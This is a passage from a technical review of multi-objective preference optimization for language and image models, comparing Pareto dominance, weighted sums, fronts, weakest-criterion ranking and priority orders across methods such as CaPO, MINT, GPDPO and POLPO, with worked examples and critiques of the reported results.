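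With three objectives, the order reverses, and DPO on agreed pairs beats MODPO on helpfulness, humour and harmlessness with all five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on agreed pairs scores 0.19, 0.10 and 0.12 on the three objectives, MODPO scores 0.03, −0.10 and 0.07, and MOPO scores 0.38, 0.21 and 0.16. The reversal is surprising because a third objective should leave fewer agreed pairs. Agnihotri and colleagues don't discuss it or report how many pairs the filter kept. The five results may not all be independent, since Mistral and Zephyr have identical scores to two decimal places on all three objectives for four methods.

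A smaller test has three possible responses. The first and third both dominate the second but conflict with each other. MOPO gives the two non-dominated responses equal probability, but this doesn't show an advantage over DPO, because by symmetry DPO trained on the two agreed pairs would do the same from a uniform starting point.

MOPO's developers designed both the artificial problem and the language-model comparisons. Agnihotri's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, presents the same test, so it isn't an independent replication.

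### Giving conflicting pairs less weight

Developers can also keep conflicting pairs but multiply their loss by a number between 0 and 1. They then need a second rule, such as a weighted sum, to label those pairs.

Suppose we label all ten pairs among the five candidates by a weighted sum, with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. Agreed pairs count fully, and we multiply the contribution of conflicting pairs by $\alpha$. If the probability of each response can change separately, the first DPO update pushes a response up each time it is chosen and down each time it is rejected. The table gives the net push.

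| $\alpha$ | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (dominance pairs only) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −3.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 1 (ordinary weighted sum) | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |

Training pushes hardest towards B, the balanced response, when $\alpha$ is below 0.5, and towards A, the most helpful and least harmless response, when $\alpha$ is above 0.5. The developer therefore has to choose $\alpha$ as well as the weights, and $\alpha$ can matter just as much.

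The factor $\alpha$ matters less when the labels are random draws from a single weighted sum, as in $D_C$. Any positive $\alpha$ then leads to the same best policy, because every pair's loss is lowest at the same differences in reward. Reducing $\alpha$ changes only how fast training reaches that policy and how well it works with limited data or a limited network. Setting $\alpha$ to zero is different because it removes the direct comparisons between non-dominated responses.

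MODPO's margin already reduces the weight of conflicting pairs, with larger reductions for larger conflicts. *Direct preference optimization with Pareto dominance constraint for online multi-objective alignment* (Xie and others, 2026) builds dominance into DPO as a constraint. Chen and colleagues adjust the combined gradient instead of the pairs. They limit the size of this adjustment and prove that training converges to points where no small update improves every objective, while still respecting the weights the user chose.

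## Rules between dominance and a weighted sum: fronts, the weakest criterion and priority order

A developer can also label conflicting pairs without weights, by sorting candidates into fronts, comparing each response's weakest score, or ranking the criteria by priority. All three rules agree with dominance when one response dominates the other, but they label conflicting pairs differently.

### Sorting the candidates into fronts

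Non-dominated sorting comes from genetic algorithms for problems with several objectives. The non-dominated responses form the first front. The non-dominated responses among the rest form the second front, and the process continues until no responses are left. Among the five candidates, the first front is A, B and C. Of the remaining two, D dominates E, so D forms the second front and E the third.

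A developer can then prefer any response in a better front to any response in a worse one. This orders seven of the ten pairs. Four of these are the dominance pairs, but the criteria conflict on the other three: A over D, C over D and A over E. D is in the second front because B dominates it, which has no bearing on how D compares with A.

The rule still never prefers a dominated response to the one that dominates it. A response enters a front only when no response left in the pool dominates it, so any response that dominates it must already be in a better front.

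Like dominance, fronts stay the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores, but they depend on the other responses in the batch. If B is removed, D joins A and C in the first front, and the rule no longer ranks D against either of them. One extra sample can therefore create or remove a preference between two other responses, which can't happen with a fixed weighted sum of the raw scores.

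### Frontier-based pairs for image models

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, use fronts to train text-to-image models. For each of 100,000 prompts, the model generates 16 images. Three reward models score them: MPS for overall human preference, VQAscore for how well the image matches the prompt, and VILA for aesthetics. The scores have different ranges, so the method, CaPO, first converts each one into an average win rate against the other images for the same prompt:

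$$R(x_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma\big(r(x_i) - r(x_j)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the raw score and $N$ is 16. VQAscore is not a Bradley–Terry model, so its win rate is the image's score divided by the sum of the two images' scores.

Calibration can't change the fronts, because a higher raw score always gives a higher average win rate. It can change the ranking by weighted sum. Among the five candidates, A falls from joint second by the raw equal-weight sum to fourth after calibration. The calibrated scores, averaged over both criteria, are 0.68 for B, 0.59 for C, 0.54 for D, 0.53 for A and 0.15 for E.

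CaPO draws the chosen image from the upper front and the rejected image from the lower front, which seems to consist of the images that dominate no other. Among the five candidates, those would be A and E, so A would be on both fronts. Lee and colleagues remove such duplicates, but they don't make clear whether A would be removed entirely or kept as a possible rejected image.

The criteria can conflict on a pair even without duplicates. If a sixth response scores 8 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, A dominates it. The upper front is still A, B and C, and the lower front is E and the new response. The criteria conflict on three of the six possible pairs.

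The training loss brings the weighted sum back. CaPO averages the three calibrated rewards with equal weights and minimises

$$\big(\Delta R - \beta\, \Delta h\big)^2$$

where $\Delta R$ is the difference in average calibrated reward between the two images and $\Delta h$ is the difference in how much more likely training has made them, which the method estimates from denoising errors. Swapping the chosen and rejected images reverses the sign of both terms and leaves the loss unchanged. The fronts therefore determine only which pairs enter training, and the equal-weight average determines the direction of each one. If A over D were a training pair, its target would be about −0.01, a slight push towards D. With DPO or IPO, a related loss that sets the same target for every pair, the labels from the fronts do set the direction.

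Lee and colleagues tested the fronts with all three losses on two models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Diffusion 3 medium (SD3-M). The weighted-sum version adds the calibrated rewards with equal weights and pairs the highest-scoring image with the lowest-scoring one. Each cell gives the percentage win rates over the original model according to MPS, VQAscore and VILA.

| Model | Loss | Weighted sum | Fronts |
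|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | DPO | 57.2 / 52.1 / 71.9 | 58.1 / 52.9 / 78.6 |
| SDXL | IPO | 57.4 / 51.1 / 66.8 | 57.8 / 52.0 / 74.4 |
| SDXL | CaPO | 61.2 / 52.5 / 75.0 | 61.2 / 54.6 / 79.2 |
| SD3-M | DPO | 55.3 / 52.8 / 55.0 | 56.7 / 53.2 / 68.7 |
| SD3-M | IPO | 54.1 / 53.9 / 58.9 | 55.5 / 54.6 / 64.7 |
| SD3-M | CaPO | 57.8 / 54.3 / 57.0 | 59.0 / 55.7 / 69.3 |

The fronts win 17 of the 18 comparisons and tie the other. The average gain is 8.4 points in aesthetics and about one point on each of the other two rewards. The pattern holds for DPO and IPO, so the CaPO loss can't be the whole explanation.

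The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ordering, though, because the weighted sum gives one fixed pair per prompt, while the fronts can supply many. With 16 images and three independent criteria, the formula from the second section gives an average of 6.5 non-dominated images. Equal weights may also not have given the rewards equal influence, because calibration gives them the same range but not the same spread. If two images have VQAscores of 0.9 and 0.6, the higher-scoring one has a win rate of only 0.6, whereas a two-point lead on VILA gives a win rate of 0.88. Lee and colleagues tested no other weights, and they used the same rewards to select the pairs and to evaluate the results. On GenEval, a separate benchmark of whether images contain the requested objects, CaPO raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.59 and SD3-M's from 0.68 to 0.71, but these gains are over the original models,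 not the weighted sum.

### Single responses near a preferred direction

Fronts can also be combined with weights, as Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *ParetoHqD* to select single responses, rather than pairs, for supervised fine-tuning. They score every response in a dataset, sort the responses into fronts, and keep enough of the best fronts to reach a minimum size. For each setting of the weights, they fine-tune a model on the 100 responses closest to a line through reward space. In a second stage, the fine-tuned models generate new responses, and the same procedure selects 50 of them for further training.

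The line starts at the ideal point, which combines the best score on each criterion, and passes through

$$W_i = r_i^{\min} + w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min})$$

For the five candidates, the ideal point is (9, 9). With equal weights, the line passes through (5, 5.5), and B is the closest response in the first front. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A is slightly closer than B. If B is removed, the method with equal weights selects D, which no weighted sum can rank first. The method can therefore select responses in a dent of the front, but rescaling one criterion changes the distances and can change the selection.

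Distance to the line doesn't measure quality. A response scoring (5, 5.5) would lie on the equal-weight line and so be closer to it than B, which dominates that response. Only the sorting into fronts excludes such responses, and it is less strict when Gu and colleagues keep several fronts. Sorting the whole dataset also means comparing responses to different prompts. A reward model trained on preference pairs learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt wouldn't affect the model's training loss, but it could move those responses to a different front.

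With Llama-2 7B and rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness, the front of trained models had a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the best of five other methods. Hypervolume measures the region of reward space that a front dominates. Training took 56 GPU hours instead of 132.

Gu and colleagues also compared the first stage with a version that takes the 100 responses with the highest weighted sum. They counted an output as collapsed if it had fewer than five words or repeated a phrase more than three times. The rate of collapsed output was 6.1% with the preferred direction and 6.7% with the weighted sum, against 35.7% after fine-tuning on the full dataset. Nearly all of this improvement comes from using a small, high-scoring set. But models trained on the weighted-sum selections covered a smaller range of trade-offs along the front, both on the original data and on a subset they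 built to have a dent in its front.

### When no reasoning path is shortest in both ways

*ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses dominance to shorten a model's reasoning. Its two criteria are the number of tokens (the word pieces a model generates) and the number of reasoning steps. Only 33.95% of the correct paths with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps. In one example, one path adds four numbers in 242 tokens and 13 steps, while another takes 348 tokens and 6 steps. Pan and colleagues call the first pattern pseudo-conciseness, because the path saves tokens by splitting the reasoning into many small steps.

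The method samples 16 paths per problem and merges steps that mean the same thing, which can produce new, shorter paths. If one correct path is shortest in both tokens and steps, it becomes the chosen response. If no correct path is shortest in both, the method uses the path on the Pareto front with the fewest tokens.

These two cases always give the same answer, apart from ties. The correct path with the fewest tokens is on the front, because nothing can dominate it without using fewer tokens. A path that is shortest in both ways also has the fewest tokens. Both cases therefore choose the response that a rule based only on tokens would select, which in the example is the 13-step answer. Pan and colleagues also give a combined score, the square root of tokens squared plus steps squared. In the example the scores are 242.3 and 348.1, and they select the same answer because the token count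 is so much larger than the step count.

Dominance matters more in selecting the rejected response. A correct response qualifies only if it has at least five more steps than the chosen response and at least 1.5 times as many tokens. An incorrect response qualifies if it has more steps and more tokens than the chosen one. In every training pair, the chosen response is therefore better on tokens and steps and no worse on correctness, so it dominates the rejected response.

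Across five reasoning benchmarks, ChainPrune reduced tokens by 28.1% and steps by 26.8% without lowering accuracy. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, it cut the output of the larger of the two test models from 7,346 tokens and 253 steps to 5,688 tokens and 225 steps. A baseline that rewards short answers cut tokens to 6,144 but raised steps to 306. ChainPrune probably did better on steps because of merging and the rejected responses, since choosing the path with the fewest tokens doesn't favour fewer steps.

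### Ranking by the weakest criterion

In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that weighted sums let a model improve on whichever criterion is easiest and neglect the others. For example, an emotional-support agent may learn to sound warm without giving useful help. Their method scores eight candidate replies from 0 to 1 on two criteria and ranks each reply by the lower of its two scores, using their sum to break ties. The highest-ranked reply becomes the chosen response and the lowest-ranked becomes the rejected one, but the method drops the pair if their lower scores differ by less than 0.25.

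The lower of each candidate's two scores is 6 for B, 5 for D, 2 for A and C, and 1 for E. A and C also have the same sum, so they remain tied. MINT would choose B and reject E, as an equal-weight sum would. But MINT ranks D above A and C, whereas equal weights and non-dominated sorting both rank D below them.

This ordering never contradicts dominance. Let $m(a)$ be the lowest of response $a$'s scores and $S(a)$ their sum. Suppose $a$ Pareto-dominates $b$, and let $k$ be a criterion on which $a$ has its lowest score. Then

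$$m(a) = r_a^k \ge r_b^k \ge m(b)$$

The sum $S(a)$ is also larger than $S(b)$, as is true for any sum with positive weights. If $m(a) > m(b)$, then $a$ ranks higher. If $m(a) = m(b)$, the tie-break puts $a$ first. The chosen response is therefore always non-dominated.

The proof needs the tie-break by sum. Responses scoring (5, 9) and (5, 6) have the same weaker score, so without the tie-break the rule wouldn't distinguish them, even though the first dominates the second. MINT would still drop this pair from training because the gap in the weaker score is zero.

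Because of the gap, the chosen response in every remaining pair scores at least 0.25 higher than the rejected response on the rejected response's weakest criterion. If $k$ is now that criterion, the chosen response's score on $k$ is at least its own minimum, which is at least 0.25 above the rejected response's minimum. The chosen response can still be worse on other criteria. If E were not among the candidates, MINT would choose B and reject A or C, giving up three points of helpfulness in one case and three points of harmlessness in the other.

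The rule has no explicit weights, but it treats a point on one criterion as equal to a point on the other. If harmlessness scores ran from 0 to 100, A's weaker score would be 9, the highest of the five, and MINT would choose A, the least harmless response. Each of the two scores in the experiments is also a weighted average. Emotional quality, for instance, is 40% validation of feelings, 30% tone and 30% timing, so a gain in tone can make up for bad timing.

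Tu and colleagues place the rule at one end of a family of averages,

$$M_p(a, b) = \Big(\frac{a^p + b^p}{2}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the equal-weight sum, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lower score. Among the five candidates, D moves above A and C once $p$ falls to about 0.6, so even a mild penalty for imbalance changes their order. The experiments use only the extreme case, where the lower score alone decides the ranking.

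### What the MINT experiments compare

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,956 pairs from ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations. The two criteria were practical help and emotional quality, and another copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored both. Tu and colleagues tested the model on 406 turns from 30 held-out conversations. MINT raised practical help from 0.53 to 0.72 and emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71, compared with the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. The weaker of the two scores rose on average from 0.37 to 0.64. A second experiment trained Gemma-3-27B on 725 pairs to act as a seller in price negotiations, and its weaker score rose from 0.583 to 0.657.

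Tu and colleagues discuss the weighted sum and illustrate it in a diagram, but neither experiment compares MINT with training on pairs selected by a sum. The gains could therefore come from training on the better of eight replies, regardless of how the developer ranks them. Testing this would take fairly little extra work, since Tu and colleagues saved all the candidates and scores so that they could form pairs under other rules. The results do show that min-selection can improve both criteria at once, at least according to the judge that also selected the pairs.

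MINT compares less favourably in longer conversations. When each model conducted whole support dialogues with a simulated user, the average weaker score over ten turns was 0.147 for the fine-tuned model, 0.292 for MINT and 0.315 for the base model, which had no supervised fine-tuning. MINT thus mostly recovered the score lost in fine-tuning. In the negotiations, its lead over the untrained model shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the rule helps in proportion to how unbalanced the starting model is, which fits these comparisons.

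### Letting the most important criterion decide

Under a priority order, also called a lexicographic order, the developer ranks the criteria by importance, and the first criterion on which two responses differ decides the pair. If $a$ dominates $b$, this rule also prefers $a$, because $a$ must be better on the first criterion where they differ. With helpfulness first, the five candidates rank A, B, D, C, E. With harmlessness first, they rank C, B, D, E, A.

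*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses a priority order to build training pairs for legal questions. Four language models answered 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with six different sets of retrieved passages. Only half of the sets contained the passage needed to answer. Another model labelled every response on whether it attempted an answer, whether the passages supported it, whether it was correct and whether it was complete.

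When the passages contain the answer, the rule checks these labels in that order. When they don't, it uses only the first label and ranks a response that declines to answer higher. Each of the 600 combinations of question and passages has four responses, which make six pairs, so there are 3,600 comparisons in total. The rule kept 1,220 of them, or 34%, and discarded the rest as ties.

With continuous scores, two responses would nearly always differ on the first criterion, so a priority order would almost never reach the later ones. Broad labels such as "correct" and "incorrect" allow ties on the first criterion, which lets the later criteria decide. Ties are more common when the passages lack the answer, because three of the four labels are then ignored. Judges were fairly consistent about which response in a pair was better, and labels from other models reversed only 1.2% of the pairs.

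The order has consequences that a developer might not want. An answer that the passages fully support but that reaches the wrong legal conclusion beats a correct answer with one unsupported secondary claim. When the passages contain the answer, an attempt that contradicts them also beats declining to answer, because attempting comes first. Franzone and colleagues say that refusing is often better than giving confident but unsupported legal reasoning, but they apply that principle only when the passages are insufficient. A developer has to be sure of the order, because no improvement on a later criterion can outweigh a difference on an earlier one.

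Training on these pairs improved the reward models, but the results depended heavily on how Franzone and colleagues balanced response lengths. The best combination added length-balanced legal pairs and general pairs about retrieved passages, and raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points. These comparisons vary the training data but not the priority order, so they don't show whether another order would work better.

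### The rules compared

In the table below, a rule respects dominance if it never prefers a dominated response to the one that dominates it. A rule can respect dominance and still produce conflicting pairs. "Scale matters" means that a strictly increasing rescaling of one criterion can change the order.

| Rule | Weights needed? | Scale matters? | Every pair ordered? | Dominance respected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
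| Pareto dominance | No | No | No, conflicting pairs stay unordered | Yes |
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes, except exact ties | Yes, if all weights are positive |
| Better front over worse front | No | No | No, responses in the same front stay unordered | Yes |
| Closeness to a preferred direction, within the best fronts | Yes | Yes | Yes, except equal distances, but used to select single responses | Not always, if several fronts are kept |
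| Fewest tokens, with a rejected path longer in both ways | No | Only through the length thresholds | No | Yes |
| Weakest criterion, ties broken by the sum | No, but the scores need a common scale | Yes | Yes, except ties on both; the minimum gap then drops some pairs | Yes |
| Priority order | No, but the criteria need a ranking | No | Yes, except identical scores | Yes |

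## Recovering pairs from responses with conflicting rewards: GPDPO

Dominance can also supply pairs during reinforcement learning, which normally scores each response with a single number. Group Pareto-Dominance Policy Optimization (GPDPO) uses dominance to build pairs from responses that an earlier method, GD²PO, discards because their rewards conflict. Xu and colleagues, a different team from the one that developed Reward Consistency Sampling, released GPDPO in October 2026. They also tested it with a summed score in place of dominance, so their paper is one of the few that compare the two rules directly.

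### Normalising each reward separately

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add the rewards and then normalise the total within each group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one response fails both checks. The normalised values are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response passes one check or both. GDPO normalises each reward first and then adds the results, which gives ±0.71 if the other response passes one check and ±1.41 if it passes both. It then normalises these sums across the whole batch to keep the size of the updates stable.

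Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model learns to call external programs, with rewards for correctness and format. Over five runs, it raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2% to 40.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly. Normalising the rewards changes how much of a gain in one offsets a loss in another. The table shows four responses to a tool-calling prompt. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, and the length reward runs from 0 to 1 and favours longer reasoning. The last two columns give the normalised values used in training, before GDPO's adjustment across the batch.

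| Response | Correctness | Length | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Q | 3 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| R | −3 | 1.0 | −0.76 | 0.40 |
| S | −3 | 0.3 | −0.96 | −1.81 |

P and Q make the right tool call, while R and S make a wrong one. R's only merit is its long reasoning. GRPO discourages R because correctness has the wider range and so dominates the sum. GDPO gives both rewards the same spread, so it encourages R, and more strongly than it encourages P.

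The wider range for correctness was a deliberate choice in *ToolRL* (2025), where shrinking it to −1 to 1 lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 points in three models. A developer who switches to GDPO has to use the weights to give correctness priority again.

### Dropping responses with mixed signals

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) leaves out responses like P and R. The group averages are 0 for correctness and 0.6 for length. P is above average on correctness and below average on length, and R is the reverse, so GD²PO sets the contribution of both to zero. A score exactly at the average counts as neutral. GD²PO also multiplies the update for each prompt by the share of responses it keeps, which is one half here.

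A softer version of the filter measures how much of a response's signal survives when the normalised rewards are added:

$$\text{SNR}_n = \frac{\big|\sum_i w_i A_n^i\big|}{\sum_i |w_i A_n^i|}$$

Here $A_n^i$ is response $n$'s normalised value on reward $i$. The ratio is 1 when all the rewards agree and near 0 when they cancel. It is 0.16 for P and 0.19 for R, so a threshold of 0.5 would also drop both.

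With rewards for correctness and length, the strict filter gave accuracy 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than GDPO on three models, but each gain was smaller than the filter's standard deviation across five runs. With a third reward for format, the softer filter gave the highest accuracy on all three models, perhaps because a strict filter drops more responses over minor disagreements when there are more rewards.

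### What the filter discards

The filter compares each response with the group average, so it misses some clear comparisons between individual responses. Q dominates P because both are correct and Q's reasoning is longer. P dominates S on both rewards. R also dominates S because their correctness is equal and R's reasoning is longer. The filter drops two responses that appear in these three dominance pairs.

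Xu and colleagues counted such cases while training Qwen3-1.7B with GD²PO. With two rewards, the filter dropped 35,937 responses over 200 steps, about 9% of those sampled. Of the dropped responses, 23% made exactly the right tool calls, and 88% dominated or were dominated by at least one of the other three responses in their group. Of all dropped responses, 44% were only dominated, 14% only dominated others, and 31% did both. With three rewards, the filter dropped about 14% of responses, and 87% of those had a dominance relation.

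Dominance between two responses also doesn't depend on the rest of the group, whereas the filter's decision can change when the other responses do.

### The algorithm

At each step, GPDPO does the following:

1. Sample four responses to each prompt and score them on every reward.
2. Apply GD²PO's strict filter to divide them into kept and dropped responses.
3. Find every dominance pair that contains at least one dropped response.
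4. Compute GD²PO's usual loss on the kept responses.
5. Add a pairwise loss on the dominance pairs, and update the model.

The pairwise loss resembles DPO's, with two changes. It measures how much more likely a response has become per token, so that long responses don't count for more:

$$u(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is also different: it is the policy that sampled the current responses, not a copy from before training. The full objective is

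$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u(y_w) - u(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where the mean runs over all the recovered pairs in the batch, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1.

The pairwise loss treats $u$ as a constant for kept responses, so it changes only the dropped ones. In the example, the pair Q over P pushes P down but doesn't push Q up, because the standard loss already covers Q. If both responses in a pair were dropped, the loss changes both. GPDPO ignores Q over S because the filter kept both. The method needs no extra sampling or scoring, because it reuses responses the model has already produced.

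### Results on API-Bank

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 3,920 tool-calling examples from the *ToolRL* data. One setup rewarded correctness and length, and the other also rewarded correct formatting. They tested the models on 597 questions from *API-Bank* (2023), a benchmark with three levels of tool use. The table gives the percentage of correct tool calls.

| Model | Rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
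|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 60.47 | 60.97 | 62.48 | 64.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | 59.80 | 61.14 | 62.48 | 63.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 64.82 | 65.49 | 64.66 | 66.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 64.15 | 62.31 | 63.32 | 65.33 |

GPDPO comes first in all four rows, but it beats the next-best method by only 15, 5, 3 and 7 questions. If the four methods were equally good, there would still be a 1 in 64 chance that the same one came first every time. That calculation assumes that nobody chose which runs to report, but each figure is a single evaluation of a "selected run", and Xu and colleagues don't explain how they selected it.

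The methods differ more clearly in their training rewards. With Qwen3-1.7B and three rewards, GPDPO's average correctness reward over the last 50 steps was 1.63, compared with 1.42 for GRPO and 1.40 for GD²PO. Each average covers about 100,000 responses, so sampling error is small, but the averages come from one run per method and from training prompts. Conflicts between rewards also fell faster with GPDPO. This could be just because its rewards were higher, since responses that all reach the maximum on every reward can't conflict.

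### Dominance against a summed score

For Qwen3-1.7B with two rewards, Xu and colleagues changed the rule that orders the recovered pairs.

| Ordering of recovered pairs | Correct (%) | Questions correct, out of 597 |
|---|---|---|
| No recovered pairs (GD²PO) | 62.48 | 373 |
| Summed score | 61.81 | 369 |
| All-criteria dominance | 63.48 | 379 |
| Pareto dominance | 64.99 | 388 |

The comparison of dominance with the summed score isolates the effect of the ordering better than those for Reward Consistency Sampling and CaPO, where the extraction rule also changed. Both GPDPO versions appear to use every ordered pair that contains a dropped response, with the same loss. A sum with positive weights agrees with dominance on every dominance pair, so it only adds conflicting pairs. Adding them lowered performance by 3.18 points and left the model slightly worse than with no recovered pairs. Xu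 and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from pairs on which the rewards agree, and not just from having more pairs.

The result may depend on which sum they used, which they describe only as an aggregated reward. That could mean the sum of the raw rewards or of the normalised ones. In the example, the raw sum ranks P above R, but the normalised sum reverses that order. The next table counts how each rule would push the two dropped responses at the start of a step, when every pair pushes equally hard.

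| Ordering | Recovered pairs | Net push on P (correct) | Net push on R (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| All-criteria dominance | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Raw sum | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Normalised sum | 5 | −1 | +1 |

The raw sum gives the most sensible update for this group, and the normalised sum gives the worst. One invented group is limited evidence, but it shows that a poor result for one sum need not apply to another. Xu and colleagues also do not report testing unequal weights, which could have given correctness priority over length.

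### How much 19 questions can show

The gap between dominance and the summed score is 19 questions, and eight of them come from the middle level of the benchmark, which has only 67 questions. Both models answered the same questions, so the uncertainty depends on how often only one of them was right. If this happened on more than about 94 questions, a gap of 19 would not be significant at the 5% level. Xu and colleagues don't report how often it happened.

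Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. In the GD²PO tests on API-Bank, which used other base models, the standard deviation of accuracy over five runs ranged from 1 to 8 points and was typically about 2 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. If it were also about 2 points here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a gap of 3.18 points would not be unusual.

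Other runs in the paper give dominance some further support. Xu and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$, which gave accuracies of 63.82, 64.99, 64.66 and 63.15. A version that used dominance to adjust the main training signal, instead of adding a pairwise loss, reached 63.82. Another that kept the original model as its reference reached 62.81. All seven runs that used some form of dominance, including the all-criteria version, scored above both the summed score and GD²PO. They averaged 63.8, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so variation between runs may be smaller in this setup than in the GD²PO tests. But only one run used the summed score, and bad luck in that run could account for much of the gap.

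The same figures make the advantage over all-criteria dominance look doubtful. All-criteria dominance scored 63.48, which is within the range that Pareto dominance produced when only $\lambda$ changed. The reported 64.99 is also the best of the four scores on the benchmark that Xu and colleagues used for the main comparison.

The pairwise loss is also weak, which is another reason for caution. At the start of a step, each pair's gradient is multiplied by $\lambda\beta/2$, or 0.005, and the loss averages over roughly 260 pairs. By this rough estimate, one pair's gradient on a dropped response is about a hundredth the size of the main loss's gradient on a typical kept response. Small gradients can add up if they consistently point the same way, but a term this weak makes it harder to rule out chance as the reason for the differences in accuracy.

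### What the tied pairs teach

Allowing ties changed the number of pairs substantially. Xu and colleagues counted the pairs containing a dropped response in the GD²PO run and grouped them by which reward differed.

| Pairs | Number | Share of dominance pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Better on both correctness and length | 6,374 | 12.2 |
| Equal correctness, longer reasoning | 29,229 | 55.8 |
| Equal length reward, better correctness | 16,818 | 32.1 |
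| All dominance pairs | 52,421 | 100 |

All-criteria dominance keeps only the first row, so allowing ties gives about eight times as many pairs. The counts from the GPDPO run are nearly the same. Because the pairwise loss is an average, adding pairs makes it more varied and changes what the model mostly learns from it, but doesn't make it stronger overall.

More than half of the pairs train the model only to reason longer. The length reward is the number of words in the reasoning section divided by 512, capped at 1. When two responses make equally wrong tool calls, the one with longer reasoning dominates, so dominance pushes R up in the example even though R's tool call is completely wrong.

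Rewarding longer reasoning in tool calling is questionable. In *ToolRL*, adding the length reward lowered accuracy on a different tool-calling benchmark from 46.2% to 33.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 53.0% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, while a Llama model gained less than a point. The smaller Qwen model's score on questions where none of the available tools was suitable fell from 56.4% to 4.5%. By contrast, ChainPrune treats fewer tokens as better, and Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments with GDPO reward answers under 4,000 tokens. Reversing the length reward would reverse all 29,229 length-only pairs, and dominance provides no basis for choosing the direction.

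All-criteria dominance leaves these pairs out, so it should have done better than Pareto dominance if they were harmful. It did slightly worse, but it also leaves out the 16,818 pairs in which one response is more correct and the length reward is equal. Those pairs may have helped enough to hide any harm from the others. Training on only the 23,192 pairs that differ in correctness would separate the two effects, but Xu and colleagues report no such run.

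The GDPO experiments suggest another solution, giving the length reward only to correct answers. Two wrong responses would then tie on length as well, so they could no longer form a pair that differs only in length. In the mathematics experiments, which rewarded short answers, this change raised GDPO's accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, although more answers exceeded the length limit. GPDPO would still form pairs of correct answers in which the longer one wins.

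## Learning from many pass-or-fail checks: POLPO

Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO) trains on dominance alone, whereas GPDPO adds dominance pairs to an objective that still relies on combined rewards. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues designed POLPO for tasks with many automatic checks, such as the unit tests for a program or the formatting rules in a user's instructions (*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, 2026). Each check is a criterion scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One response dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more.

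A single response can usually satisfy all of these criteria, unlike helpfulness and harmlessness. A program that passes every test dominates every program that fails any, so a developer never has to make a trade-off between finished programs. The choice of ordering matters earlier in training, when most of the model's programs pass only some of the tests.

### Three unfinished programs

Suppose we run three programs on the same three tests. Program X passes the first two, with results (1, 1, 0), Y passes only the third (0, 0, 1), and Z passes only the first (1, 0, 0). Developers often use an all-pass reward, which is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, or a pass-rate reward, which is the share of tests passed. The table shows the preferred program in each pair.

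| Rule | X and Z | X and Y | Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass reward | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Pass-rate reward | X | X | Tie |
| Pareto dominance | X | No order | No order |

The all-pass reward gives X and Z the same score, even though X improves on Z. The pass-rate reward ranks X above Z, but it also ranks X above Y, the only program that passes the third test. GRPO would normalise the pass rates to 1.41 for X and −0.71 for both Y and Z, so training would make Y less likely. Dominance ranks X above Z but does not rank Y against either of them.

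No single score can reproduce the dominance row by treating "no order" as a tie, because if Y tied with both X and Z, then X and Z would also tie with each other.

Repeating a test also leaves dominance unchanged, because a copy adds no new way for two programs to differ. But if the test suite contained three copies of the third test, Y would pass three of the five tests and X only two, so the pass rate would favour Y. Test suites often check some behaviours more heavily than others, and a pass rate gives those behaviours more weight.

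### From comparisons to a loss

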